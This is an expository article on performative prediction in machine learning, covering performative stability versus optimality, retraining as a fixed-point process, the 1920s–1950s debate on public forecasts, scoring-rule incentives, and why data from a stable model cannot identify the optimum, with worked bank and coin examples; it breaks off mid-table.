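# Performative stability: models that are optimal on the data their own deployment produces

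## Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the data on which its builders later judge it. A model is performatively stable if, among the models its builders could have chosen, it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces, so refitting it to those data returns the same model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced this condition to machine learning. Economists were already debating the underlying problem in the 1920s, when they argued over whether anyone can publish a correct forecast to a public that reacts to forecasts.

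The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Similarly, a prediction is performative when it causally influences the outcome or data it targets.

### Learning from data that stay put

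Supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, uses past examples to build models that make predictions. Each example pairs features, which are facts known beforehand (such as a loan applicant's income and payment history), with an outcome observed later (whether the applicant defaulted). A model uses the features to predict the outcome. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and also for the model itself.

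A loss function scores each prediction against the outcome. Under squared loss, a predicted default probability of 0.2 gives a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the borrower defaults and (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 if the borrower repays. The risk of a model θ on a distribution D, written Risk(θ, D), is its average loss on data drawn from D. If a fifth of borrowers default, predicting 0.2 for everybody has a risk of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Predicting 0.3 for everybody has a risk of 0.17, and the best single prediction is 0.2, the actual share of defaults. Training searches for the θ with the lowest risk.

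That search relies on D staying the same whichever θ the builders choose. This is approximately true for many tasks. For example, people's handwriting stays the same however well a program reads the postcodes they write.

### When the data react

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A prediction that helps cause the outcome it predicts is self-fulfilling. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the bank could perhaps fix this problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate. The bank would still face a harder problem, because customers who learn of the model may change their payment patterns to suit it, and the correlations in the bank's old records would then stop holding.

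Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to be self-negating. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and fill it up, an example Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use in *Performative Prediction*. The same thing can happen when a crowd leaves a concert and an accident has partly blocked the main road. The service recommends a small country road to everybody because it looks faster, and soon it no longer is. Performativity requires only that people use the prediction, and these drivers do so without trying to game the service.

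A prediction's effect on the outcome can be useful. Some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If that help leads a pupil to graduate, the prediction was wrong but served its purpose.

### The distribution map and retraining

To put all these cases into one formalism, Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a distribution map, a rule that assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that appears once θ is deployed. The map says nothing about why the data change; interest rates, strategic customers and crowded roads all fit. The average loss of a model on the data its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

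PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

θ appears twice in this expression because it determines the predictions and also influences the data. Ordinary training ignores its influence on the data.

Suppose a toy version of the bank gives every applicant the same predicted default risk p, and the default rate is 0.2 + 0.25p because a higher p means a higher interest rate. The bank's old records date from before it made any predictions (p = 0) and contain 20% defaults. The best fit to those records is therefore p = 0.2, with a risk of 0.16, as computed above. Once the bank deploys that model, 25% of borrowers default, so the model's performative risk, its average loss on these borrowers, is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.

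The usual remedy when a model drifts away from its data is to retrain it. Formally, retraining (or repeated risk minimization) means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting the model with the lowest loss on them, deploying that one, and so on:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

The retraining map, G, takes each deployed model to its successor. In the toy bank, the first retraining gives p = 0.25, which produces a default rate of 26.25%; the next gives p = 0.2625, which produces about 26.6%. With further retraining, p rises towards 4/15, or about 0.267, where the predicted and actual default rates are equal and retraining changes nothing. A performatively stable model is a fixed point of G like this one. Perdomo and colleagues proposed seeing retraining as a process that can settle into an equilibrium, whereas practitioners often regard it as an endless effort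 to keep up with changing data.

The bank in the toy example could solve for 4/15 directly only because the formula for the default rate was given. Real builders generally do not know the distribution map. They see the data that their deployed models produce and have to guess at the rest.

The other feature of the basic framework is that it has no memory, which is a simplification. Deploying the same model at two different times must yield the same distribution, and the environment reacts to each model, in the words of Kehrenberg and colleagues, "as if it were the first model deployed". This is surely false of some borrowers, since a default brought on by last year's interest rate can stay on a credit record after the bank has replaced its model. The framework also leaves out changes in the data that the model doesn't cause, such as a rise in defaults during a recession. Later work has added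 memory, but the basic version isolates a single cause of change so that researchers can work out its effects.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The toy bank has a prediction that is right on average after everybody has reacted to it. Such a prediction may not always exist, and Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting") that none could exist for the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, wrote this when many of his colleagues hoped to chart the course of the economy with the new statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument, any forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome being forecast. Correcting the forecast for the expected reaction does not obviously help, because merchants will then react to the corrected forecast.

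Two papers replied in 1954, using the same idea. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which doesn't affect events because the forecaster keeps it to himself, from a public one. The question was whether a public prediction can come true even though it changes events.

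Suppose a published forecast gives a candidate a vote share of p, and she actually receives a share of R(p) once voters have seen it. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, and the forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

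R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that R(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result for several quantities at once.

Take an underdog effect of the form R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, in which each extra point of predicted support costs the candidate 0.6 points of actual support. Setting p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.8, so the forecast that comes true is p = 0.5. A forecaster who does not know R might still get there by trial and error, publishing each outcome as the next forecast. Starting from 0.9:

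| Round | Published forecast | Outcome | Distance of forecast from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.260 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.644 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.414 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.552 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.469 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.519 | 0.031 |

Each new forecast overshoots 0.5 because the effect is self-negating, but the distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.6 in each round. This is a simple case of retraining, and it converges because the outcome reacts mildly enough to the forecast. With R(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is still 0.5, but repeatedly updating the forecast from a start of 0.9 would make it alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

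So Morgenstern was wrong if he meant that a reacting public makes correct forecasts impossible in principle. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that a correct forecast may exist without anybody being able to find it, because computing it requires knowing R, and therefore how far the public will believe the forecast. There can also be no correct forecast if the public's reaction is discontinuous. Suppose the candidate gets 70% of the vote when the forecast puts her below 50%, and 30% otherwise, because her supporters then stay at home. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast comes true.

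Randomizing the forecast partly solves this problem. A forecaster who picks 0.49 or 0.51 by coin toss publishes 0.5 on average and sees an outcome of 0.5 on average, though each forecast misses by 0.21. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomized predictions of bounded outcomes can be accurate in this averaged sense, however abruptly the outcomes respond. It also gives efficient methods for finding such predictions, whereas the 1954 papers had shown only that a correct forecast exists.

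Economists and philosophers have also questioned whether the theorem's assumptions fit the social world. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) studies Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes the more basic objection that the substance of Simon's proof lies in its assumptions about society, not in its mathematics. This seems right as far as it goes, because the theorem assumes that people's reactions form a definite function R, which topology cannot establish.

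When people imitate one another, more than one forecast may be correct. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam might. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a forecast of a run can cause the run, and a forecast of calm can preserve the calm. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy would not be a reason to prefer one to the other.

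### From one forecast to a model

Researchers in statistics and machine learning largely ignored this debate until recently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the convergence of retraining as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 theorem, but they identify three differences between the two settings.

The most consequential difference from the 1954 setting is in what the forecaster can choose from. A machine-learning model comes from a limited class, such as the linear functions of an applicant's features, and that class may not contain a perfect predictor even when the data do not react to the model. In the 1954 setting, a forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast can beat it. A stable model is only the best in its class on the data its own deployment produces. It still makes errors, and another model might have made fewer on the data its own deployment would have produced,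 so a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

Both features and outcomes can change in response to a model. In the older papers, only the outcome (a price or a vote) changed. A family that learns a school-success model counts the books in the home can buy books, which changes the features but may well not change the pupil's abilities. The distribution map covers both kinds of change because it describes features and outcomes jointly.

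A macroeconomic forecast is a single public number about the whole economy, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction for each person. One borrower's predicted risk sets that borrower's interest rate, and the combined effect across many borrowers shifts the data. A smooth curve relating one forecast to one outcome is not enough to describe this shift, so theorists need an assumption about how far the population's distribution of features and outcomes moves when the model's parameters change.

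## The definition of a performatively stable model

The definition of stability itself assumes nothing about how strongly a population reacts. It needs only a loss function, a class of models to choose from and a distribution map. Given these, Perdomo and colleagues call a model θ_PS performatively stable if

θ_PS ∈ argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

Here "argmin" stands for the set of models in the class with the lowest risk, and ∈ means "belongs to". Written out, the condition is that

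Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every model θ in the class.

θ_PS appears twice on the left for the same reason that θ appears twice in the performative risk. On the right, another model θ makes the predictions, but the data stay as they were. This is the comparison that builders make when they retrain, because they try other models on data collected while the current one was in use.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the main reason for seeking stability was to remove the need for retraining.

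Someone who wants the lowest loss after deployment needs a different comparison. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

θ_PO ∈ argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Now θ varies in both places, so each model is evaluated on the data it would produce, and the quantity to minimize is the performative risk PR(θ). A stable model is one of the candidates, so PR(θ_PO) cannot exceed PR(θ_PS), but an optimal model need not be stable.

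The two comparisons disagree in the toy bank example. The default rate was 0.2 + 0.25p, and the stable prediction was 4/15, with a performative risk of 0.196. On the data from that model, a prediction of 0.2 has a higher risk, 0.200, so the bank sees no reason to switch. But if it did switch, interest rates would fall, only 25% of borrowers would default, and the risk would be 0.190. The optimal prediction is even lower, p = 0.15. The default rate is then 23.75%, so the model underestimates defaults by almost nine percentage points, but its performative risk is only 0.189 because defaults are rarer.

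### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the builders predict that the outcome Y will be 1 with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is

1/2 + μX + bθX,

where μ measures how much X affects the outcome regardless of any prediction, and b is the feedback strength (the original paper writes ε for it). Let μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2, and let the class contain every θ from 0 to 1. Without feedback, the best model would be θ = 0.2, which predicts 70% for X = +1 and 30% for X = −1.

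Suppose the builders have deployed a model φ. The actual probability is then 1/2 + aX, with a = 0.2 + 0.2φ. Under squared loss, the risk of any model θ on these data is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = (1/4 − a²) + (θ − a)².

The term 1/4 − a² is the variance of Y, which no model can reduce on these data. The term (θ − a)² is the squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities.

Retraining holds a fixed, so the best choice is θ = a, and the retraining map is G(φ) = 0.2 + 0.2φ. The stable model solves θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ_PS = 0.25. Starting from 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and each round reduces the distance from 0.25 to a fifth of its previous value. For other values of μ and b, the stable model is θ_PS = μ/(1 − b).

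To find the optimum, set φ = θ, so that a moves along with θ. The performative risk becomes

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²,

which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2b) = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of Y = 1 when X = +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without feedback | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
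| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

For X = −1 the numbers are the mirror image: the optimal model predicts 16.7%, and 23.3% occur.

The model with the lowest performative risk also has the largest error in its probabilities. Raising the prediction from 75% to 83.3% pushes the actual chance up to 76.7%, and an outcome is easier to predict when its chance is further from 50%. The variance falls by 0.0086, from 0.1875 to 0.1789, while the exaggeration adds only 0.0044 to the risk. If b were negative, so that predictions were self-negating, the optimal model would understate the probabilities instead. At b = −0.2, for example, the stable model is 0.167 and the optimal one is 0.143.

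The next table gives the risk of each of the three models on the data that each of them produces.

| | Data from θ = 0.2 | Data from θ = 0.25 | Data from θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of θ = 0.2 | 0.1940 | 0.1900 | 0.1833 |
| Risk of θ = 0.25 | 0.1925 | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| Risk of θ = 0.333 | 0.2011 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

A model is stable if it has the lowest risk in the column for its own data. The model 0.25 meets this condition, with a risk of 0.1875. The optimal model is the one with the lowest risk on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each model is evaluated on its own data, and that risk is 0.1833. Builders who have deployed a single model can fill in only one column.

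This also explains why retraining would replace the optimal model. Its builders would see the outcome occur 76.7% of the time where they had predicted 83.3%. Refitting would give θ = 0.267, which has a risk of only 0.1789 on the data the optimal model produced. But deploying the new model would change the data, and its performative risk would be 0.1860, worse than the optimal model's 0.1833. Further retraining would move the model back towards θ = 0.25, which has a performative risk of 0.1875.

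As explained earlier, a stable model may fail to be optimal because its class contains no perfect predictor. The stable and optimal models can also differ when the class contains the exact probability for every deployed model, as in the coin example. They differ there because Y stays random even when the prediction is accurate, and the prediction affects how random Y is.

### Fixed points, incentives and games

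In terms of the retraining map G, the stability condition is G(θ_PS) = θ_PS, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining.

Several models can tie for the lowest risk, which complicates the definition slightly. If a data set records each applicant's income in two identical columns, a linear model can split the weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction, so retraining might return different parameters with the same risk. Perdomo and colleagues let G pick any one of the tied models, whereas Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the condition with ∈, as above, so that a stable model only has to be among the best. Retraining may therefore replace a stable model, but never with one that does better on the same data.

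Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also write that, given the data collected after deployment, the builders of a stable model have "no incentive to deviate" from it. This restates the inequality, assuming the builders care only about the loss and take the data as given. A builder who knew the distribution map might well have an incentive to deviate, as the toy bank would.

Game theory makes that difference precise by treating the builders and the population as two players. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. The builders choose a model θ, and the population's reply is D(θ), by the definition of the distribution map. The pair θ_PS and D(θ_PS) is a Nash equilibrium because the builders cannot lower their loss by changing the model while the data stay fixed, and the data are already the population's reply to that model.

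In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and anticipates the other's reply. Similarly, a builder who could foresee D(θ) for every θ would pick the model with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the performative optimum. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compare performative optima to Stackelberg equilibria and stable models to Nash equilibria, and use the link with Nash equilibria to study how hard stable models are to compute.

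In strategic classification, the game is literal because people change their features, at some cost, to get a better decision. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants want a low predicted risk of default. Consider a single feature with weight θ. An applicant who changes it from x to x′ gets a benefit of −θx′ and pays a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2ε). The best choice is x′ = x − εθ, so applicants shift a feature further when the bank gives it more weight. Here the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the game between bank and applicants. In other cases, the game is only an analogy. For example, borrowers who default because their interest rate was high are not pursuing a goal by defaulting, and the definition of stability does not require them to.

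### Predictions that match the outcomes they cause

Under squared loss, if the class contains every function of the features, a model is stable if, for every x that occurs in the data it produces, its prediction equals the average outcome among people with those features once the model is in use. This is because the average squared error of a prediction p for people who share feature values x is the variance of their outcomes plus the squared difference between p and their average outcome. On fixed data, only the difference depends on p, so the best prediction is the average outcome. The stable coin model meets this condition, since it predicts 75% and the observed rate is 75%. A published vote forecast with p = R(p) meets it too, so the forecasts of the 1954 papers are a special case of stable models.

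Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, derive the corresponding result for probability forecasts. A scoring rule rewards an expert according to the probabilities she reported and the outcome that followed. It is strictly proper if an expert who believes the probabilities are q maximizes her expected score only by reporting q. One example is the quadratic rule, under which the score is twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Another is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is the negative of the loss commonly used to train language models.

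Let f(p) be the probabilities of the outcomes once the expert has reported p, and let S(p, q) be her expected score for reporting p when the true probabilities are q. A report p* is stable if it maximizes S(p, f(p*)) over all reports p. Since f(p*) is fixed here, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score only to the report p = f(p*). Under such a rule, p* is therefore stable if and only if p* = f(p*).

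Oesterheld and colleagues use p* = f(p*) as their standard of honesty because the expert still believes such a report after making it. They consider a stable report more desirable than an optimal one because readers can rely on it when making decisions. This reverses the usual ranking in performative prediction, where stability often serves as a proxy for low performative risk. The right ranking seems to depend on whether a prediction is meant to inform people or to keep a loss low.

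Their example is a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a bank run, which readers then use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula equals p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are stable. The expected quadratic score is 0.82 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.52 at 0.6. But the newspaper would get the highest expected score, 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain, after which the probability of a run is 0.946 by the formula. A forecaster rewarded by this score would do best to exaggerate the risk and help bring the run about.

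Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any smooth strictly proper rule and under mild conditions on how f is drawn at random, an optimal report that gives every outcome a positive probability almost never satisfies p = f(p). A small departure from an accurate report lowers the expected score in proportion to the square of the departure. The departure also shifts the outcome probabilities, which changes the expected score in direct proportion to the departure. For small departures this second effect is usually larger, so moving the report in one direction or its opposite usually raises the expected score.

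The bank run also shows that the word "stable" can mislead. The definition requires only that retraining leave the model unchanged, not that retraining lead back to it from a nearby model. The forecast 0.6 is performatively stable because updating it returns 0.6. But suppose the newspaper publishes 0.61 and then repeatedly updates its forecast to the actual probability. The first update gives about 0.612, and the forecast keeps rising towards 0.9. If it starts slightly below 0.6, it falls towards 0.1 instead.

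### Stable relative to what?

A model is stable only with respect to a particular loss, model class and distribution map. Changing any one of these can make a stable model unstable.

A stable model's probabilities are guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the toy bank measures absolute error, |outcome − p|, instead of squared error. When fewer than half of the borrowers default, the single prediction with the lowest average absolute error is 0. The default rate in this example never exceeds 45%, so the only stable prediction is 0, even though 20% of borrowers default when the bank predicts 0.

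Adding a penalty on large parameters, a common practice called regularization, also changes the loss. In the coin example, a penalty of 0.2θ² moves the stable model from 0.25 to 0.2, which predicts 70% when the actual rate is 74%. That model is stable for the penalized loss but not for the plain squared loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can make retraining converge but can also destroy the meaningful equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues object to regularization for their purposes because a regularized scoring rule no longer rewards honest reports, even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

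The choice of class can matter just as much. Suppose the builders of the coin model can choose only between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3. With 0.2 deployed, the best fit would be 0.24, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.3, so 0.2 is stable. With 0.3 deployed, the best fit would be 0.26, which is closer to 0.3, so 0.3 is stable too. Neither is stable once the builders can choose any value from 0 to 1. In general, a model that is stable in a large class is also stable in any smaller class that contains it, because removing alternatives cannot create a better one.

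The distribution map also depends on what people do with the predictions. If the toy bank raised its interest rates more steeply with predicted risk, so that the default rate became 0.2 + 0.5p, the stable prediction would rise from 0.267 to 0.4 even if the borrowers' underlying circumstances stayed the same. A team that changes how it uses a model's predictions may therefore have to retrain the model, even if it was stable before.

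Researchers also disagree about what the map should take as its input. In the original definition, the data depend on the parameters θ. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) make the data depend on the prediction function f_θ, arguing that the predictions are what matters once a model is in use. They give the example of a social media platform whose model rejects a post. The post's author edits and resubmits it in response to the rejection, not the model's parameters.

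This choice makes little difference for a simple linear model, where different parameters normally give different predictions. In a neural network, however, many parameter settings can give identical predictions. If the data depend only on the predictions, these settings all produce the same data and have the same loss on them, so either all of them are stable or none is. It then makes more sense to look for unique stable predictions than for unique stable parameters, and Mofakhami and colleagues prove a result of this form.

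### Approximate stability

Builders work with finite samples and stop training before they reach an exact minimum, so in practice a model can be stable only approximately. The literature measures how far a model θ is from stability in three ways:

- **Excess loss.** This is Risk(θ, D(θ)) minus the lowest risk that any model in the class has on D(θ). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call a model approximately stable if this difference is below a chosen tolerance.
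- **First-order gap.** Anagnostides and colleagues use the slope of the loss at θ on the data from θ. They multiply this slope by the step to another model in the class and ask how large a reduction in loss the result suggests. The gap is the largest such reduction over all models in the class.
- **Retraining distance.** This is the distance between θ and G(θ), or how far the parameters move in one round of retraining.

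For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the three measures are:

| Model | Excess loss | First-order gap | Retraining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.0044 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

By all three measures, 0.25 is exactly stable, but the measures rank the other two models differently. The model at 0.2 is closer to stability than the optimal model by excess loss and retraining distance, but further away by the first-order gap. At θ = 0.2 the loss falls as θ increases, and the model class allows θ to go up to 1. The first-order gap counts the whole step from 0.2 to 1, even though the loss would start to rise again after 0.24.

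These disagreements matter little for most theory. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least α > 0 in every direction, a first-order gap of δ guarantees a retraining distance of at most √(δ/α). Conversely, for smooth losses on a bounded class, a small distance guarantees a small gap. But the two tolerances can differ in size. When α = 1, a gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.1. Retraining distance also depends on the units of the parameters, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can change it a thousandfold without changing any prediction.

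The choice matters more when the loss is not convex in the parameters, as with neural networks. For a convex loss, a first-order gap of zero is the same as exact stability, because any point from which no small step reduces the loss is a global minimum. Without convexity, such a point may be only a local minimum, and a quite different model could do better on the same data. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) still adopts a first-order condition, because the data may have several best-fitting models, in which case G is not well defined. Its "stationary" stable models are a weaker target than the original one, but probably a more realistic one for large networks, whose builders usually cannot verify that they have found a global minimum.

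First-order stability also doesn't imply that a model minimizes the performative risk, because the slope it uses treats the data as fixed. At the stable coin model this slope is zero, but the slope of PR(θ), which includes how the data change with θ, is −0.1. A slightly larger θ would therefore lower the performative risk, although one couldn't tell this from the current data.

Excess loss extends directly to builders who pick a model at random for each prediction or period. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call such a random choice a stable mixture if no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture's models jointly produce. A single stable model is the special case in which one model has probability 1. Stable mixtures matter mainly when no single stable model exists or nobody can find one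 efficiently.

Builders can estimate all three measures for a deployed model from the data it produces. None of them is the model's distance from an exactly stable one, which in the linear examples equals the retraining distance divided by 1 − b. At θ = 0.2, the coin has a retraining distance of 0.04 and lies 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 from the stable model. In a linear problem with a feedback strength of b = 0.9, the same retraining distance would put the stable model 0.4 away. Builders cannot estimate b from the data of one deployment, because they need to see how the outcomes change when the predictions do.

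## What data from a stable point can and cannot refute

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how builders can check whether their model is stable using only data from its current deployment, without knowing the distribution map. The builders keep the model in use, collect data, find the model in the class with the lowest risk on those data, and compare the two. If the deployed model does as well as the newly fitted one, it is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model".

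"Optimality" here could mean that no model in the class has a lower loss on these data, or that none would have a lower loss once deployed. The check tests only the first claim, because it doesn't evaluate other models on the data their own deployment would produce.

A failed check doesn't settle the second claim either, since even the coin's optimal model, with its exaggerated probabilities, would fail.

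### Learning and steering

How much the check leaves open becomes clear when the performative risk of a rival is split in two. Suppose θ_PS is deployed and stable, and θ′ is any other model in the class. Then

PR(θ′) = Risk(θ′, D(θ_PS)) + [Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ_PS))].

The equation holds because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same risk. The first term is the rival's loss on the present data, which the builders can compute without deploying the rival. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this term "learning". The bracket is the change in the rival's loss when its own data replace the present data. Lowering the loss through this change is "steering", and the bracket can be negative even if nobody intends to steer. A video platform learns when it discovers what its visitors like to watch, and steers when it moves their viewing towards something that better suits its objective.

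Stability puts a floor under the first term. Because θ_PS has the lowest risk in its class on D(θ_PS),

Risk(θ′, D(θ_PS)) ≥ Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) = PR(θ_PS).

A rival model in the class can have a lower performative risk than the stable model only if deploying it would change the data in a way that reduces its own risk by more than its disadvantage on the present data. The builders haven't observed this steering effect.

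In the coin example, the stable model 0.25 has a risk of 0.1875 on its own data, and the rival 1/3 has a risk of 0.1944 on the same data. The builders can therefore calculate that the rival would have to gain more than 0.0069 from steering to be worth deploying. It would in fact gain 0.0111, but the data from 0.25 are equally consistent with that gain, no gain, or a loss.

The required gain is still worth computing, because it grows with a rival's distance from the stable model and may be implausibly large for some rivals. But it rarely rules a rival out. Squared loss cannot fall below zero, so the most a rival could gain from steering is its whole risk on the present data. The data alone can rule out every rival only if the stable model's loss is already zero.

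### The same data with different optima

Two distribution maps can agree at θ_PS and differ at other models. Builders who deploy only θ_PS draw their data from the same distribution under either map, so any statistic they compute has the same distribution under both. If the two maps have different optima, no analysis of these data can identify the right one, however large the sample.

The coin has many such maps. When θ = 0.25 is deployed and stable, the data reveal that outcomes with X = +1 occur 75% of the time, and hence that μ + 0.25b = 0.25. This is one equation with two unknowns, and all three of the following coins satisfy it:

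| Effect of X alone (μ) | Feedback strength (b) | Share of Y = 1 seen when X = +1 | Optimal θ | Lowest performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.333 | 0.1833 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | 75% | 0.214 | 0.1857 |

The builders should raise θ if they have the first coin, leave it alone if they have the second, and lower it if they have the third. They can't tell which coin they have, so they don't know which way to change θ, or whether to change it at all.

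A deployed model usually gives different people different predictions, so its builders see outcomes at many levels of predicted risk. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain why this variation is generally not enough to determine how predictions affect outcomes. They study cases in which a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and does not change that person's features. They want to estimate the average outcome that people with features x would have if their prediction were set to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted.

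A typical model is deterministic, so everybody with features x gets the same prediction f(x). For example, applicants a lender rates as risky pay higher interest, but they also have lower incomes or worse payment histories. The lender's records contain no two applicants with the same features and different predictions, so the lender cannot separate the effect of the interest rate from the effect of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in this situation the effect of predictions is not identifiable in general, even if the lender has recorded every prediction. Identifying it requires an additional condition, such as randomness in the predictions.

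In their linear model, the average outcomes at a stable point do not determine the strength of the feedback. Let the average outcome be g(x) + αŷ, where g(x) is the part due to the features, ŷ is the prediction, and α is the strength of the feedback. If the stable model f predicts every average outcome correctly, then f(x) = g(x) + αf(x). For any value of α, choosing g(x) = (1 − α)f(x) satisfies this equation and gives the same average outcomes. A lender can therefore attribute all of the differences in default rates to the borrowers' circumstances (α = 0) or half of them to its own interest rates (α = 0.5), and both accounts fit equally well.

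A model that keeps performing as expected may also be subject to strong feedback. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues derive how much a model's loss rises when it is fitted to data collected under one deployed model and evaluated on data collected under another. For squared loss, their upper and lower bounds coincide, so the rise is exactly α² times the average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions. If α = 0.5 and the predictions differ by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.0025. At a stable point, retraining returns the same predictions, so the difference is zero and the loss doesn't rise, however large α is. If a lender's models have stopped going wrong after each update, the feedback may be weak, or it may be strong and the model stable.

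### A bank with two correct predictions

The coin has only one stable model. The following example, constructed for illustration, has several. A bank again gives every applicant the same predicted default risk p and charges a higher interest rate when p is higher. This time the default rate is

R(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³).

The actual default rate, R, rises from 5% when the bank predicts 0 to 95% when it predicts 1, most steeply in the middle. The predicted and actual rates are equal at 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941. All three predictions are stable, but retraining leads away from the middle one, as with the newspaper's bank-run forecasts. The slope of R, which is roughly the factor by which each round multiplies a small deviation, is 0.3 at the two outer points and 1.35 at the middle one. A bank that starts at 0.4 retrains to 0.367, then to 0.324, and ends up at 0.059. A bank that starts at 0.6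 retrains to 0.633, then to 0.676, and ends up at 0.941.

Both outer predictions are exactly right, and both have a squared loss of 0.0556. The bank at 0.941 predicted that 94.1% of borrowers would default, and 94.1% did. It would have seen the same result if the default rate were 94.1% at every interest rate. That constant rate is another distribution map that agrees with R at this point, but 0.941 would be the optimal prediction under the constant map and is not optimal under R.

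The next table splits the performative risk of several predictions from the point of view of the bank at 0.941.

| Prediction | Risk on data from 0.941 | Change due to steering, if R holds | Performative risk, if R holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.941 | 0.0556 | 0 | 0.0556 |
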